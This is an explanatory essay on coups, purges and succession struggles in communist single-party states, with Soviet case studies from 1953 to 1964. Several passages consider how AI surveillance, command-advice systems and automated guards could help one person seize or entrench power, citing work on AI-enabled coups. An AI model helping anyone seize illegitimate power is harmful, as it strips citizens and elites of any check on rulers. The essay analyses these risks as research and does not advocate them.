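# Seizures of power inside single-party autocracies with advanced AI

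## What counts as a seizure of power inside a ruling party?

A single-party autocracy is a state in which one party holds the government and no rival may compete for it. The surviving communist examples are China, Vietnam, Laos, Cuba and North Korea; the first, the Soviet Union, lasted until 1991. A small group at the top of the party chooses the leader, and all or part of that group can sometimes remove him. The struggle takes place mostly in secret, among a few dozen people with posts in the party, the army and the security services, and it can be over in days. The winner commands the army and the police. Advanced AI matters to these struggles because it could do some of the work that leaders and plotters have always needed other people to do, such as watching colleagues and, eventually, standing guard.

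A leader's *ruling coalition* is the group of people whose support he needs to stay in power. They back him in return for office, income and safety, and he keeps his side of the bargain because they can remove him.

### Four events and one arrest

A *coup* is an illegal attempt by people inside the state to remove the leader by force or the threat of force. A *palace coup* is a coup by members of the leader's own inner circle, who usually need few troops and little public violence. In a *purge*, the leader or the dominant faction removes members of the elite by dismissing, arresting or killing them. *Personalization* is the gradual process by which one leader takes for himself powers that a ruling group used to share. A *succession struggle* is a contest to replace a leader who has died or seems about to die or leave office.

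In this invented example, a nine-member Politburo runs a communist party between the party's larger meetings. Its members are the general secretary, who leads the party; the premier; the speaker of the legislature; the army's top general; the security minister; the head of party discipline; the propaganda chief; the party boss of the capital; and the head of the leader's private office. One evening, officers of the guard regiment stop the security minister in a corridor, take his phone and drive him to a villa outside the city.

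The arrest of a minister who controls police is a purge if the general secretary ordered it, and the newspapers will report it as a corruption case. The same arrest is the first step in a palace coup if the premier, a general and the capital's party boss ordered it to get the minister's police out of the way before forcing the general secretary to resign, with his health as the stated reason. If the general secretary died the day before, there is no sitting leader to overthrow, and the arrest is part of a succession struggle.

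Personalization becomes visible only over a longer period. The general secretary has the minister arrested, leaves the seat empty and puts the police under a commission he chairs. Two years later he does the same with the general's job. No single step looks like a seizure of power, but afterward his colleagues can no longer outvote him.

Some cases are hard to classify. If five of the nine vote to remove the general secretary at a properly called meeting, and the party's larger Central Committee confirms their decision, the dismissal is lawful. But the minutes could be the same if one of the five had ordered the guard regiment to stand at the door during the meeting.

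Zambia and China provide real examples of personalization. *How Dictatorships Work* (2018), by Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz, describes how Kenneth Kaunda of Zambia chose his party's executive committee alone until 1967. The party then held its first internal elections, the committee split along ethnic and regional lines, and Kaunda took personal control of it again. The book argues that a leadership group that owes its seats to the dictator cannot restrain him. An essay in China Leadership Monitor lists norms that once restrained China's top leader, including retirement ages and a tacit agreement not to pursue the most senior officials for corruption. None of them remains fully intact under Xi Jinping, general secretary since 2012.

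Scholars disagree about what counts as a coup. Geddes and colleagues count only overthrows by members of the regime's own military, whereas the political scientists Milan Svolik and Philip Roessler count any replacement of a dictator by insiders. Neither definition fits a ruling party well, because the first excludes a plot by civilians who have police support and the second includes an orderly vote to remove the leader. It makes more sense to ask whether the removal broke the rules and whether it was backed by force.

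The definition of a seizure of power affects how many are counted. In the data of Geddes and colleagues, coups account for 35 percent of the endings of dictatorships between 1946 and 2010, more than any other cause, and elections come second at 26 percent. But these data record the end of regimes, meaning a ruling group together with its basic rules for choosing leaders. Communist Party rule in China is a single regime that has outlasted several leaders, and a coup that replaces one general with another from the same command council does not count as an ending. *Are coups good for democracy?*, by Derpanopoulos, Frantz and colleagues, gives the Nigerian coup of 1975 as a case in which the dictator lost power but the regime stayed.

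The 35 percent therefore doesn't measure how often a party's inner circle removes its own leader. Svolik's research comes closer because it counts leaders. *Xi Jinping's Succession Dilemma*, an Asia Society essay from early 2024, summarizes it as finding that insiders brought down two-thirds of deposed authoritarian rulers. That fraction excludes rulers who died in office and covers all kinds of dictatorships. Communist regimes have a distinct record of few military coups and many purges.

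### Who can lawfully remove the leader

Communist parties elsewhere copied their basic structure from the Soviet party, and the names of the bodies barely differ from country to country. (The Soviet Politburo was called the Presidium from 1952 to 1966.) China's version is based on two documents, the 2022 party constitution (China Daily 2023) and the state constitution, both available in English from China Daily.

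| Body | What it does | Its lawful power over the leader |
|---|---|---|
| National Congress of the party | Meets every five years; elects the Central Committee and the discipline commission | Indirect: it can elect a different Central Committee |
| Central Committee | About 200 full members; meets in a "plenum" at least once a year | Elects the general secretary; can strip its own members of party posts |
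| Politburo | About two dozen members; acts for the Central Committee between plenums and convenes them | Can discipline a Central Committee member first and seek the plenum's approval later |
| Politburo Standing Committee | The innermost group, seven people in 2022; the general secretary must come from it | Shares the Politburo's authority between plenums |
| Central Military Commission (CMC) | Commands the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which belongs to the party | None |
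| Ministries of public security and state security | Run the police and the intelligence service | None |
| Central Commission for Discipline Inspection | Investigates party members | Can look into a case, but works under the Central Committee |
| National People's Congress | The state legislature | Can remove the president and the chair of the state's military commission, but not the general secretary |

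The bodies that control the guns and files have no legal authority over the leader. The Central Committee has some, but it controls neither guns nor files. Under Article 23 of the party constitution, a plenum of the Central Committee elects the general secretary, but the article contains no procedure for dismissing one. That leaves a plenum two ways to remove a leader. It could elect somebody else, on the theory that the power to fill an office includes the power to replace its holder. Or it could treat the leader as an offender, because Article 42 allows a plenum to strip any Central Committee member of party posts by a two-thirds vote, and the general secretary is a member.

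The party has used the disciplinary route against its generals. In October 2025 it expelled a group of generals, including eight Central Committee members, shortly before a plenum, which then replaced eleven committee members, according to The Standard's *Chinese Communist Party elite body replaces 11 members at key meeting*. This purge followed party procedure, but nobody has tried to use the same disciplinary article against a sitting general secretary.

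A two-thirds vote to remove a living leader would be hard to win. According to the CPC Central Committee's *Communique of the First Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2022), 203 full members attended the plenum that gave Xi his third term, so removing him there would have taken 136 votes. Filling a vacancy takes far fewer. Asia Society worked through the party's quorum rules and found that 13 Politburo members are enough to hold the meeting that calls a plenum, 103 Central Committee members are enough to hold the plenum, and 52 of those could in theory appoint a new general secretary. No contender would want to rely on so thin a margin, and he would also need the army, the security services and the propaganda system. Still, the gap between 52 and 136 suggests that a living leader is much safer than a dead leader's chosen heir.

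The general secretary also controls whether a vote to remove him can be held, because the Politburo convenes the plenum and he convenes the Politburo. Article 3 obliges every party member to oppose "all factional and clique activities" and to uphold Xi's position as the core of the party. It is therefore an offence for his colleagues to count votes against him in advance, so a lawful majority would have to form without anyone having organized it.

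A party discipline commission may make preliminary checks on a member of the party committee at its own level, but it must report to that committee if it wants to open a case. If the suspect belongs to the committee's inner standing committee, the case goes to the discipline commission one level up. The central commission has no commission above it, so this procedure doesn't work for members of the central standing committee.

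Removing China's general secretary would not necessarily remove him as commander of the army, because the chairmanship of the Central Military Commission is a separate office. Deng Xiaoping held it for most of the 1980s while other men served as general secretary. Plotters would have to win a vote on each office, or risk leaving the dismissed general secretary in command of the troops.

It is doubtful how far party rules would bind people in a crisis. Joseph Torigian's dissertation *Prestige, manipulation, and coercion* argues that weak institutions are the defining feature of one-party states, and that personal standing and ties decide who wins. But contenders still want to appear to act legally, so the power to call a meeting or interpret a quorum rule is worth fighting over.

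### Why officers wait for one another

A plot against the leader needs other people to go along with it, or at least to stay in barracks. In *Seizing Power* (2014), Naunihal Singh treats a coup as a *coordination game*, a situation in which each person's best move depends on what he expects the others to do. Officers mostly want to avoid civil war and being on the losing side, so they join whichever side they expect to win. Singh uses data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants to reject two other explanations, that the stronger side wins and that the more popular side wins.

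To illustrate the mechanism with invented numbers, suppose an officer gets 10 points for ending up on the winning side, none for ending up on the losing side, and 2 extra points for backing the side he prefers. If he likes the leader and thinks the plot has probability p of succeeding, he expects 10(1 − p) + 2 points from staying loyal and 10p from joining the plot, so he does better by joining once p is above 0.6. An officer who detests the leader does better by joining once p is above 0.4. Although they prefer different sides, both officers will join the plot if they think its chance of success is 70 percent, and both will stay loyal if they think it is 30 percent.

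An officer's p depends on the other officers, who are making the same guess about him. Widespread loyalty and widespread defection are both stable, and an army can switch from one to the other within hours without anyone changing his mind about the leader. Plotters therefore try to change what officers expect each other to do. According to a review of the book in Australian Outlook, Singh calls this "making a fact", and plotters do it by bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has already joined them. The review also notes that plots by higher-ranking officers succeed more often. That fits the theory, since a chief of staff, unlike a captain, can summon the other commanders and present the outcome as settled.

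A wrong guess is expensive. About half of all coup attempts fail, and the officers behind a failed one face dismissal, prison or execution.

Singh's evidence comes from military coups, and applying it to a party committee is a modest inference. Suppose five of the nine Politburo members in the invented case want the general secretary gone. Each will act only if he expects the other four to act too. To find out, he has to ask, and the first man he asks can save himself by reporting the conversation. The leader can therefore survive even though most of his colleagues would prefer someone else, provided they never learn this about each other.

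### Three levels of AI

Arguments about AI and coups easily slide between machines that exist and machines that do not, so it helps to keep three levels apart.

Tools that *watch and sort* are already in use. They search camera footage, phone records, bank transfers and travel bookings, and flag people or meetings for a human investigator. They make a plotter's first conversation more dangerous, because two officials who have no work reason to meet leave a trace when they do.

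Systems that *advise commanders* combine reports from many units, estimate what is going on and propose orders, but a human officer still decides. If Singh is right that an officer acts on his estimate of who is winning, then whoever controls what these systems show headquarters has a new way to "make a fact" by convincing officers that one side is sure to win.

Systems that *replace people*, which are still a prospect, would do the work of guards, soldiers and officials themselves. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) notes that even dictators depend on others to carry the weapons and staff the ministries. Machines that fully replaced those people could obey a single person, who would then no longer need human supporters for a coup. The paper envisions AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons development and cyberattack, and can control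 robots that do a soldier's physical work. In April 2025 it described such AI as far beyond the systems of the day. Software has advanced quickly since then, but as far as outsiders can tell, no ruling party has handed its leader's guard or its capital garrison to machines.

Replacing only some of an army's soldiers with automated forces can still matter. Davidson and colleagues point out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep the other forces from intervening. If those few battalions were automated, human officers would still wait to see which side the rest of the army took, but they would know that one side already had troops that would not wait and could not switch sides.

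## Why do communist regimes rarely suffer military coups but often purge their elites?

During the Cold War, armies overthrew governments in most parts of the world, but hardly ever communist ones. *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability* (Levitsky and Way, 2022) lists twenty regimes since 1900 that came out of violent social revolutions, including the Soviet Union, China, Vietnam, Cuba, Yugoslavia and Albania. The military overthrew two of the twenty, in Bolivia and Guinea-Bissau, and neither country had a communist party in power. Communist officers have stayed loyal even when the leader purged them. Stalin removed about 90 percent of the top military command in 1937 and 1938, and the army did not rebel.

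### How rare the coups are

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) provides the standard list of coups, which Powell and Thyne have kept up to date. The list includes only open attempts by soldiers or other insiders, and an attempt counts as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Most researchers take their classification of dictatorships from *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz), which sorts 280 regimes by who controls policy, appointments and the security forces: a ruling party, a group of officers, a royal family, or one man and his narrow circle.

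Zhu Qi (2024) joined the two datasets in *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*. The last column of the table is a rough calculation from that paper's totals of 491 coup attempts in about 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year).

| Type of regime | Share of country-years | Share of coup attempts | Attempts per 100 country-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 5.6% | over 22% | about 16 |
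| Personalist | 13% | 23% | about 7 |
| Dominant-party | 22.6% | 16.7% | about 3 |

Party regimes face about a fifth as many coup attempts per year as military regimes, but their rate is not far below the average for all countries, about 4 per 100 country-years. The category also combines Leninist parties with Mexico's long-ruling PRI and Tanzania's ruling party, so these figures can't give a separate rate for communist regimes.

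Once a coup is under way, the type of regime seems to matter little. Zhu Qi finds that about half of all attempts succeed whether a party, a junta or a strongman is in charge. So whatever protects party leaders from coups works mainly by preventing attempts.

### Four explanations for loyal armies

Levitsky and Way argue that this loyalty comes from revolution. Revolutionaries come to power as the old army falls apart, and they build a new one out of their own fighters. They then attack property owners, churches or foreign powers, which usually leads to a civil or foreign war, as it did in seventeen of the twenty revolutions. If the regime survives, its leaders have learned to stick together, and its generals and politicians are largely the same people. The party can also place political commissars, party officers who watch over commanders, in every unit, because there is no older officer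 corps to object. Kwame Nkrumah tried to put commissars into the army that Ghana had inherited from colonial rule, and the officers' anger contributed to the coup that toppled him in 1966.

The best statistical support comes from Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues (2020), in *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability*. Their model covers 4,665 country-years and controls for income, growth, population and oil. In any given year, a revolutionary regime's risk of a coup attempt is about 43 percent lower than that of another dictatorship. The estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with a reduction of anywhere from 3 to 66 percent. The model also doesn't control for whether a party ruled or whether that party was communist, so party rule may explain part of the reduction.

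Revolution doesn't fully explain why communist regimes rarely suffer military coups. Levitsky and Way's list of revolutionary regimes excludes those that the Soviet army set up after the war in Poland, East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria, yet no army in these countries overthrew the party leadership before the upheavals of 1989. The theory's broader claim, that revolutionary regimes last longer, also depends on a few cases. With regime type held constant, the result is no longer statistically significant at the usual threshold once Lachapelle and colleagues remove Mexico, the Soviet Union and China. This is a harsh test because it removes the cases that fit the theory best, but the full sample has only twenty regimes.

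A second explanation is that officers have careers in the party. A colonel who can expect to be a general with a Central Committee seat in ten years has a reason to wait, even if he loses a dispute now. On this view, any well-run ruling party, communist or not, should face few coups. *How Dictatorships Work* (Geddes et al.) reports that coups became rarer after dictators who had seized power by force created a party.

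But a party that exists only in name is not enough to prevent coups. Levitsky and Way point to party-based governments in Pakistan in 1958 and Ghana in 1966 that collapsed as soon as they ran into trouble. Cuba is a harder case for this explanation, because the army stayed loyal throughout even though Fidel Castro ruled without a party until 1965 and the Communist Party held no congress until 1975. Party careers also keep officers loyal only while the party can offer them a future. In August 1991 the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB, the state security service, joined an attempt to seize power from Mikhail Gorbachev, which failed within three days. Both men had already risen as high as the system allowed, and the system was breaking down.

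*Counterbalancing* means dividing armed power among separate forces so that none can seize the state alone. The Soviet Union had troops under the KGB and the interior ministry, and China has the People's Armed Police. Erica De Bruin's *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020) studies security forces in 110 countries between 1960 and 2010. It finds that rival forces make a coup attempt less likely to succeed but do not clearly discourage attempts. It also finds that creating a new force raises the risk of an attempt in the following year, because the army resents it. Counterbalancing may well have made a difference in particular crises, but it does not explain why officers in communist regimes so seldom attempt coups.

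The last candidate is foreign threat. An army that expects an invasion has less time for politics, and its officers know that a coup could help the enemy. But a force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow him, a problem known as the *guardianship dilemma*. Daniel Mattingly studied how China's leaders handle it in *How the Party Commands the Gun* (2022), using more than 10,000 appointments in the People's Liberation Army. He found that they favour officers with personal ties to themselves when the danger is domestic, and promote more on competence when it is foreign. The study shows how party leaders manage the risk, but not whether their method prevents coups, because it covers only one country, which has had no successful military coup. Foreign threat alone also doesn't prevent coups. North and South Vietnam fought the same war, but officers in the South overthrew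 their government in 1963 and again in 1964, while the North's army never overthrew its own.

The most persuasive common factor is that the party built or rebuilt the army as its own. Revolution produced such armies in China and Vietnam, and Soviet occupation produced them in much of Eastern Europe, where plotters would also have faced Soviet troops. In Lachapelle and colleagues' data, communist regimes installed by a foreign power also tended to break down less often than other dictatorships, which weakly supports this explanation.

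### Bulgaria, Poland and Grenada

In April 1965 the Bulgarian security service broke up a plot against Todor Zhivkov, the party leader. The plotters included Ivan Todorov-Gorunya, a member of the Central Committee, and General Tsvyatko Anev, who commanded the Sofia garrison. Several had been partisans during the Second World War. Their shared service gave them enough trust in one another to conspire, although such service is supposed to hold a communist elite together.

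In December 1981, the leader of Poland's communist party brought in the army because the party had grown too weak to govern. General Wojciech Jaruzelski, who was already first secretary of the party, prime minister and defence minister, declared martial law on December 13 to crush Solidarity, the independent trade union. A council of officers took charge of the country. This resembled a military coup, but Jaruzelski removed no sitting leader.

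Grenada is the clearest exception to this pattern. The New Jewel Movement, a small Marxist party, had seized power in 1979. In October 1983 most of its Central Committee sided with the deputy prime minister, Bernard Coard, against the prime minister, Maurice Bishop, and put Bishop under house arrest. A crowd freed him on October 19. Soldiers recaptured and shot him the same day, and General Hudson Austin announced that a military council now ruled the island. The United States invaded six days later. The party's attempt to discipline its leader became a coup within a week because Bishop had supporters in the street and Coard's side could keep power only by using troops.

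### Whom leaders purge, and when

No count described here shows that communist leaders purge more often than other dictators, though popular histories of communism are full of purges. Levitsky and Way even write that there were no purges in Cuba, Vietnam, Mozambique or Nicaragua. That is too strong for Cuba, where a firing squad shot General Arnaldo Ochoa, one of the country's most decorated officers, in 1989. But they are right that mass purges on the scale of Stalin's or Mao's were exceptional. Communist regimes do stand out in how rarely their purges meet armed resistance.

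The fusion of party and army protects the party from its army, but it also helps to explain why leaders purge their elites. In a party that won power by fighting, generals sit on the ruling committees, command old loyalties and have a claim to the top job. This makes them political rivals to the leader as well as military commanders, whereas in a state where soldiers keep out of politics, a general is a threat only if he has troops and is willing to use them.

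Goldring and Matthews (2021), in *To Purge or Not to Purge?*, traced 572 members of sixteen ruling bodies between 1922 and 2020, including the Soviet and Albanian politburos, China's Politburo Standing Committee and the equivalent body in Mozambique. They counted a purge only when someone lost every leading post in the party, state and army. Dictators purged 31.7 percent of the people who were in the ruling body when the regime began and 10.5 percent of those who joined later. The gap remained after they allowed for age, length of service, career background and differences between countries.

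Founding members are dangerous to a leader because they bargained for their offices when the leader needed them, filled their ministries with people who owed them jobs, and knew from years of conspiracy or war which colleagues would keep a secret. Later arrivals usually owe their seats to the leader and inherit someone else's staff. A military or security career made no statistically clear difference to a person's chance of being purged.

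Leaders also seem to consider the victim's friends when they choose a punishment. Of the 46 founding members who were purged, 23 went to prison or house arrest and two were executed, whereas 20 of the 45 purged later arrivals were executed. Goldring and Matthews reason that killing a founder makes him a martyr, while exile leaves him free to plot. Their figures overstate the leniency toward founders because they count only punishments within three years of a person's exit. Grigory Zinoviev, a founding member of the Soviet leadership, lost his Politburo seat in 1926, and Stalin had him shot in 1936. Goldring and Matthews also chose the sixteen bodies for variety and the availability of sources, so the percentages do not describe dictatorships in general, though more than half of the 572 people sat in the four party bodies named above.

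*Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (Sudduth, 2016) examines when dictators purge elites. Sudduth searched news archives for 438 leaders in 111 autocracies from 1969 to 2003 and noted each year in which a leader dismissed, replaced or demoted rival officers or security ministers for political reasons. Leaders did so in 10% of leader-years (320 of 3,200).

Sudduth found that leaders purge when the risk of a coup is low for their country, and that the lower the risk, the higher the rank of the officials they purge. To illustrate why, suppose the generals have a 10 percent chance of a successful coup this year and expect a 30 percent chance in two years. The leader can dismiss enough of them to reduce the later chance to 10 percent, and those who remain lose nothing by waiting. If he dismisses more, they do better to attempt a coup immediately. If the generals are already as strong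 as they will ever be, even a small purge gives them a reason to attempt one.

Some leaders have misjudged this. In Uganda, Milton Obote tried to undermine his army commander, Idi Amin, who overthrew him in 1971. In Pakistan in 1999, Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, and the army took over within 17 hours. In Guinea-Bissau, President Vieira set off a military rebellion in 1998 by dismissing his chief of staff. His regime, which had fallen by the next year, was one of the two on Levitsky and Way's list that the army destroyed.

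When leaders purge also depends on how they came to power. Those who took office through a coup purged most in their first years, when everyone had just seen how many officers backed them. Those who took office in other ways, as communist general secretaries usually do, purged least at the start and more as their time in office went on. A new general secretary can therefore be expected to purge little at first, which gives his colleagues only weak evidence that they will be safe later.

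Sudduth has the least evidence on the most secretive communist regimes. The dataset omits North Korea, Mongolia and East Germany because news reports about them were too scarce, and it begins in 1969, after Stalin's rule. Still, the argument suggests that AI surveillance would lead to more purges if it made plotting harder for a time. It also suggests that if a leader's colleagues could see that an AI system under construction would soon shut them out of power for good, they would have a reason to act before it was finished.

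### Why colleagues let it happen

Other elites may let a purge go ahead because they are waiting for a better moment to act, or because the victim leaves a vacancy. Goldring and Matthews note that a dictator has only so many posts to give out, so when one man is purged, the others tend to compete for what he had instead of rallying around him.

Party meetings make it harder still to defend a victim. In 1948, as Tito's quarrel with Stalin escalated, Sreten Žujović tried to speak against Tito at a meeting of the Yugoslav Central Committee. The other members overwhelmingly denounced him and accused him of spying for the Soviets, and he went to prison. Any member who agreed with him could see that it was dangerous to say so.

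Fear of outside enemies adds to the pressure on elites to stay loyal. Levitsky and Way describe how Leon Trotsky, a hero of the Russian civil war who despised Stalin, pledged loyalty to Stalin's ruling group even after it had shut him out. He thought splitting the party while foreign powers seemed ready to attack would be worse than losing. Levitsky and Way conclude that Stalin and Mao could purge so freely because their elites were exceptionally cohesive. This reasoning is somewhat circular, because they infer cohesion from the elites' silence during the purges and then use it to explain that silence. Officials who hated each other would have been just as quiet if they feared the secret police.

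Members of a leader's inner circle may profit from their own insecurity. *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (Zeilberger 2024) shows in a formal model that a leader must pay them more when they feel no safer under him than under a challenger, which gives them some reason to tolerate purges that spare them.

A purge is safest for the leader when most of those watching believe it will end before it reaches them. Francisco Macías Nguema of Equatorial Guinea reportedly had ten of the twelve ministers in his first cabinet murdered. His nephew, the deputy defence minister, concluded that he might be next and overthrew him in 1979. Trials of named "cliques" and corruption cases help convince onlookers that a purge is limited, though they may also have other purposes. Commanders of troops remain the riskiest targets. *Brothers in Arms No Longer* (Goldring and Matthews, 2023), a study of dictators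 who took power through coups, argues that removing people who control armed force hurts a ruler more because he also needs them against enemies outside the regime.

### What a low coup rate leaves out

A communist party is well protected from its army, but its leader may still be in danger from his colleagues. Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup excludes committee votes, purges and plots that the police break up in advance, so it misses most of the conflict between a leader and his colleagues. In Albania, Enver Hoxha had shared power with his prime minister, Mehmet Shehu, since the end of the Second World War. Shehu died in 1981, officially by suicide, and Hoxha purged the officers connected with him. Their struggle for control of the state is not counted as a coup.

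The Loop's *Dictators beware! Creating nominally democratic institutions won't prevent your overthrow* summarizes research by Sudduth and Nam Kyu Kim, who distinguish coups that remove the whole ruling group from "reshuffling" coups, in which insiders replace the leader but keep the regime. Parties and legislatures help deter reshuffling coups because insiders can pursue the same goal through them. These institutions do little to deter plotters who want to overthrow the regime itself. Reshuffling coups made up less than 38 percent of the attempts in the study, so a legislature gives a dictator limited protection.

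Communist parties appear to have gone further than most dictatorships in blocking both kinds. Their senior officers are party members with much to lose if the system falls, and their politicians can fight each other in committees. Any coup that does occur is likely to be led by people already near the top. Albrecht and colleagues, using data on coups from 1950 to 2017, find that coups from the top of the hierarchy succeed more often than others and tend to leave the regime in place. A general secretary therefore has less to fear from a discontented colonel than from the few people who can both convene the leadership and command troops.

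## How were Soviet leadership struggles decided between 1953 and 1964?

Members of the Soviet Presidium tried to remove one of their own three times in the eleven years after Stalin's death. In June 1953 they arrested Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the police. In June 1957 most of them tried to oust Nikita Khrushchev, the party's first secretary, and failed. In October 1964 a different group ousted him. Historians know a good deal about these struggles because Russian archives opened in the 1990s, but the record is incomplete. Nobody has found minutes of the meeting at which Beria was arrested, nobody took minutes during the four decisive days of 1957, and Khrushchev's side edited the transcript of what followed.

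### June 1953: arresting the man who controlled the guards

When Stalin died on March 5, 1953, a Presidium of ten men took over. Georgy Malenkov became premier. Beria became one of his deputies and head of the interior ministry (the MVD), which now included the political police. Nikolai Bulganin headed the defence ministry, and Khrushchev ran the party's central office.

Over the next three months, Beria tried to win goodwill by reopening the worst of Stalin's recent cases, forbidding torture and freeing the wife of Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister. Joseph Torigian's book *Prestige, manipulation, and coercion* finds that he had few real policy differences with his colleagues, but they were afraid of his files. He had arrested a former investigator who could testify against Malenkov and Khrushchev, and Bulganin later told the Central Committee that Beria had kept recordings of five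 Presidium members, including Bulganin himself. Beria denied ordering any eavesdropping on the leaders, and there is no reliable evidence that he was planning a coup.

The main difficulty for the plotters against Beria was security in the Kremlin, where they met. In Khrushchev's account, printed in Time's *Khrushchev*, the Presidium's bodyguards obeyed Beria and would be sitting in the next room, and officers had to hand in their weapons when they entered the Kremlin. Khrushchev recruited General Kirill Moskalenko, an air-defence commander, and ten other generals and marshals joined, including Georgy Zhukov, the most famous Soviet commander of the Second World War. Bulganin arranged for them to keep their guns and, according to Malenkov's assistant, brought them in by car. Another marshal had already refused to take part, which an automated guard might not be able to do.

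On June 26 the officers waited in a room next to the meeting. Malenkov pressed a hidden button, and they came in and seized Beria. It is unclear how many Presidium members expected an arrest. Malenkov's draft speech proposed only moving Beria to the oil industry, and Anastas Mikoyan, the trade minister, later claimed he had agreed to nothing more. One officer remembered that several members jumped out of their seats and Zhukov told them to sit down. Khrushchev recalled no formal vote.

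Beria's own men were guarding the building, so Moskalenko and four other officers kept him in a lounge until about midnight, when thirty armed officers arrived to replace the guards. They then drove him out in a military car. According to History Today's *Lavrenti Beria Executed*, they took him first to Lefortovo Prison and then to a bunker under Moskalenko's headquarters.

The plotters also needed the Moscow garrison, whose commander, Pavel Artemyev, had risen through the police and supported Beria. Zhukov suggested a large exercise at Kalinin, northwest of the capital, that Artemyev would have to attend, and proposed Moskalenko as Artemyev's temporary replacement. Moskalenko stationed two tank divisions, the Kantemir and the Taman, in the city. Troops surrounded the MVD's buildings, and the top leaders got new bodyguards.

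The outside world saw almost nothing of Beria's arrest. The CIA's *Chronology of Recent Events in the Soviet Orbit* (1953) records that he missed an opera at the Bolshoi on June 27. The Central Committee approved the arrest afterward, in July, and one speaker said he had heard of it only the day before. Party rules entitled Beria to be present when the committee decided his case, but his colleagues kept him in a bunker, where he could not reach his troops or say what he knew. A special court tried him in December, and one of its eight judges was Moskalenko, who had arrested him. The Los Angeles Times' *Izvestia Relates Last Moments of Stalin’s Police Chief* reports that Beria and six aides were shot immediately after sentencing.

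### June 1957: a majority that lost

Khrushchev used the next four years to push his colleagues aside. He had Malenkov removed as premier in 1955 and Molotov as foreign minister in 1956. In May 1957 he criticized Molotov in front of writers, many of whom were not party members. By June, seven of the Presidium's eleven full members wanted to remove him: Molotov, Malenkov, Bulganin (now premier), Lazar Kaganovich, Kliment Voroshilov, Maksim Saburov and Mikhail Pervukhin. Khrushchev later labelled them the "Anti-Party Group".

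Khrushchev's opponents chose Tuesday, June 18, when two of his voting allies were away, which left him and Mikoyan facing six votes. Bulganin had also let Zhukov, by then defence minister, leave for exercises 65 kilometres from Moscow. *'She Saved Him'* (Brown, 2025) reconstructs the day from the unedited record of the later plenum. The group had lunch with Khrushchev and pressed him to call a Presidium meeting at once, supposedly to settle the speeches for an anniversary in Leningrad. But he had a press conference with Hungarian journalists at three o'clock, so they had to wait until four.

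Mikoyan used the delay to whisper to Ekaterina Furtseva, head of the Moscow city party, that something was going on. She answered that they must get Zhukov. Leonid Brezhnev, who like Furtseva was a non-voting member of the Presidium, slipped out of the press conference to telephone for help. Accounts differ on which of them called whom, but Zhukov drove back at 120 kilometres an hour and reached the meeting late. The session broke up before the majority could complete its vote because Khrushchev and Bulganin were due at a reception that evening.

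Over the next three days, Khrushchev's allies played for time with long speeches; Furtseva reportedly spoke for hours. Military planes and KGB cars brought Central Committee members to Moscow. The KGB had taken over the political police in 1954, and its chairman, Ivan Serov, owed his position to Khrushchev. Zhukov told the Presidium that the army would not support removing the leadership. On Friday about twenty Central Committee members came to the door and demanded a full plenum. Serov and Marshal Ivan Konev were prominent among them, and most of the others were also from the army or the police. Saburov said that officers had come that day and tanks would come the next, and the majority gave in.

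The plenum opened on Saturday, June 22, and lasted a week. The group wanted to discuss Khrushchev's high-handedness, but Zhukov turned the discussion to Stalin's terror. He read from documents that he said showed Molotov and Kaganovich had authorized the execution of 38,679 people, and he described 58 volumes of the marshals' private conversations found in Malenkov's safe. According to a former police official, Serov had supplied the execution documents and destroyed those that compromised Khrushchev. Kaganovich asked Khrushchev whether he had signed execution papers himself in Ukraine. The question was fair, but by then the audience was shouting down the accused. The plenum expelled Molotov, Malenkov and Kaganovich from the Central Committee and made Zhukov, Furtseva and Brezhnev full members of the Presidium.

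### Why Khrushchev dismissed Zhukov

Zhukov lost his post as defence minister four months later. He broadly supported Khrushchev's policies, so policy does not explain his fall. Zhukov had no vote in the Presidium in June, but one of Khrushchev's allies had told him beforehand that the army would do whatever was needed if he ordered it. Zhukov had also offered to arrest the majority. He could have used the army against Khrushchev in the same way.

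Zhukov's support for Khrushchev had also been qualified. Dmitri Shepilov, the Central Committee secretary who sided with the group, recalled that during the June meetings Zhukov passed Bulganin a note proposing to reprimand Khrushchev and leave him in place for the time being. Zhukov admitted suggesting that the party replace its first secretary with a less powerful secretary for general issues. In October, Presidium member Nikolai Ignatov brought this up against him.

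Khrushchev moved against Marshal Zhukov, the defence minister, while Zhukov was on an official visit to Yugoslavia and Albania that began in early October 1957. The Presidium dismissed him as minister on October 26, the day he returned, and a plenum then expelled him from the Presidium and the Central Committee. The charges were that he had weakened the party's political officers in the army and set up a school for special-operations troops without telling the Central Committee. Konev and Moskalenko, who had worked with him in the earlier struggles, joined the attack. Zhukov had been influential because the politicians were split, and he lost that advantage when they united in October.

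### October 1964: removal by appointment

By 1964 Khrushchev was humiliating the people he had promoted. In August he told Dmitry Polyansky, a deputy premier, that he could not rely on him. Mikoyan thought Khrushchev had provoked the plot against him by promising to bring younger people into the Presidium after his holiday.

Brezhnev and his allies approached colleagues one at a time. When the Ukrainian party leader, Petro Shelest, suggested that they hold a meeting and discuss the problem, Brezhnev replied that whoever spoke first would be the first to go. When Brezhnev heard that Khrushchev might have found out, he wept and said they would all be shot. A former bodyguard of Ignatov's had in fact warned Khrushchev's son, but Khrushchev asked Mikoyan to look into it and left for the Black Sea.

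The plotters against Khrushchev had the support of the KGB chairman, Vladimir Semichastny. The KGB guarded Khrushchev and ran the secure telephone lines, so the plotters did not have to get anyone past his guards. The defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, agreed to keep the army out of the dispute. On October 12, 1964, Brezhnev telephoned Khrushchev to call him back to Moscow for an urgent meeting, and Semichastny met him at the airport the next day. While the Presidium criticized Khrushchev, the KGB changed the guards at his home.

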